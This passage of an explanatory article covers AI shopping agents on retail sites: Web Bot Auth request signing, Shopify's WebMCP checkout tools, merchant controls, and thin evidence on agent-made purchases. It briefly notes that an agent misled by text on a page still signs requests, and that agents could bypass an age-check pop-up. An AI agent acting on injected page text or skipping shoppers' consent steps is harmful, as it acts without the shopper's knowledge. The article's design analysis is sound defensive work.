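Agents from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Instinct faced similar obstacles on other sites, according to a report from The Verge relayed in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) distinguishes sites that block agents for security or mistake them for scrapers from those that exclude them by choice, as Amazon did with Muse. Better identification can fix a mistake, but it won't persuade a retailer that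 doesn't want agents.

Meta, Walmart, Stripe and other companies have started work on an open standard for agents to communicate with businesses, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. Shopify already asks browser agents to identify themselves with Web Bot Auth.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing web requests. The company that runs the agent first creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website. A signed request to a shoe shop might then include these lines, with the key and signature shortened:

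```http
GET /products/running-shoes HTTP/1.1
Host: shoes.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796083200;expires=1796083260;
  keyid="kP3x...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:m7Qx...:
```

The exchange has four steps:

1. **The agent signs the request.** Its software uses the private key to sign the parts listed in `Signature-Input`. Here they are the shop's domain and the address of the company running the agent. The signature is valid for 60 seconds.
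2. **The site finds the public key.** It goes to the directory at `agent.example` and looks for the key that matches `keyid`. It can keep a copy for later requests.
3. **The site checks the signature.** If someone has changed a signed part, used another private key or sent the request too late, the check fails.
4. **The site decides what to allow.** It might let this agent skip the human-verification button but limit how many orders it can place in an hour.

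A security company that screens visitors for the site can do the last three steps, so a small shop doesn't have to build them.

The signature is much better evidence of an agent's identity than the name its browser gives, because a scraper can call itself Muse but would need Meta's private key to sign as Muse. Someone could copy a signed request and resend it before it expires, so careful sites also require a number that the agent uses only once.

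A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the request. It doesn't prove which shopper the agent is working for, or whether she agreed to buy the shoes. An agent misled by text on a page will sign its requests as usual. The signature in this example also doesn't cover which product the agent is looking at or any delivery address it might send later.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the company is honest. Anyone can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests, including a gang that tests stolen cards, so the site still needs to decide which companies to trust. If sites admit only a short list of well-known agents, a small developer can sign every request correctly and still be shown the button.

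Signing is also harder for an agent that runs on the shopper's own computer. If a developer put the same private key in every copy of a browser extension, a user could extract it and sign anything in the developer's name. The developer could keep the key on a server and have the server sign each request, but then the server would need a way to tell real copies of the extension from fakes.

### What merchants can control

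The only documented off switch is still Hydrogen's `webMcp` setting. Shopify released the new version of Hydrogen for general use in October. Hydrogen's documentation describes the setting only for the storefront, so using it may not remove the checkout tools.

Many agents can click and type, so a lack of tools wouldn't keep them away. A merchant who wants to exclude them needs a bot defence, which might also block some human customers. For most merchants, it makes more sense to check that agents can complete a purchase. Developers can turn on WebMCP's testing setting in Chrome to see which tools a store offers and where an agent gets stuck.

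An agent that uses tools may never deal with a pop-up, because it can call `update_cart` while the pop-up is still open. If the pop-up is a newsletter offer, the merchant only loses a possible subscriber. But if a wine shop relies on a pop-up to ask visitors their age, the agent could fill the cart without anyone answering. The shop would do better to put the age check in the checkout.

An app can add a step to checkout, such as an age check or an optional survey. Shopify leaves these steps to the shopper, so the agent can't answer for her without her knowledge. Each step interrupts the purchase, which is harder to justify for an optional survey than for an age check. Merchants can decide which steps are worth keeping.

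In October, Shopify added UCP's buyer consent feature to its server tools for carts and checkouts. An agent that has asked a shopper about her data choices, such as whether she accepts marketing emails, can now send her answers with the order, without a pop-up. This consent is separate from her permission to pay.

Orders from Shop MCP appear in the merchant's admin pages alongside other sales. Purchases through the browser tools happen in the shopper's own session, so they probably look much like orders she placed by hand. Without attribution from the agent, merchants may struggle to tell whether agents bring in new customers or just fill in forms for existing ones.

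### How many purchases agents make

In its third-quarter results, published on 3 November, Shopify reported a 3.3-fold rise in orders referred by AI. PYMNTS's *Shopify Revenue Jumps 32% as Agent-Driven Commerce Surges* (2026) links the company's growth to people using agents to evaluate and buy products. But referred orders include those that people complete themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many were placed by agents.

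The 3.3-fold rise is even less informative about the checkout tools. The quarter ended on 30 September, so the tools were available for only its last three days, and Shop MCP's new version came out two weeks later. The rise could also represent few orders, depending on the starting level. If AI had referred one order in a thousand, it would now refer about one in 300. Rijo's report describes these orders as "still a trickle".

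Black Friday was the season's first large test with the tools in place, but Shopify's sales totals include every kind of order. If agents had placed 0.1% of the weekend's sales, that would be about $18 million, which nobody could detect in the total. Weekend sales also grew more slowly than third-quarter sales, so there was no sudden jump in the totals that agents might explain.

Shopify's engineering article links to Chrome's usage counts as a sign that more web developers are adopting WebMCP. These counts generally give the share of page loads on which a website uses a feature, so, like the registration figures from Chrome's trial, they may largely reflect Shopify's own release. It would be more useful to know how often `complete_checkout` ends in an order, which Shopify is best placed to count.
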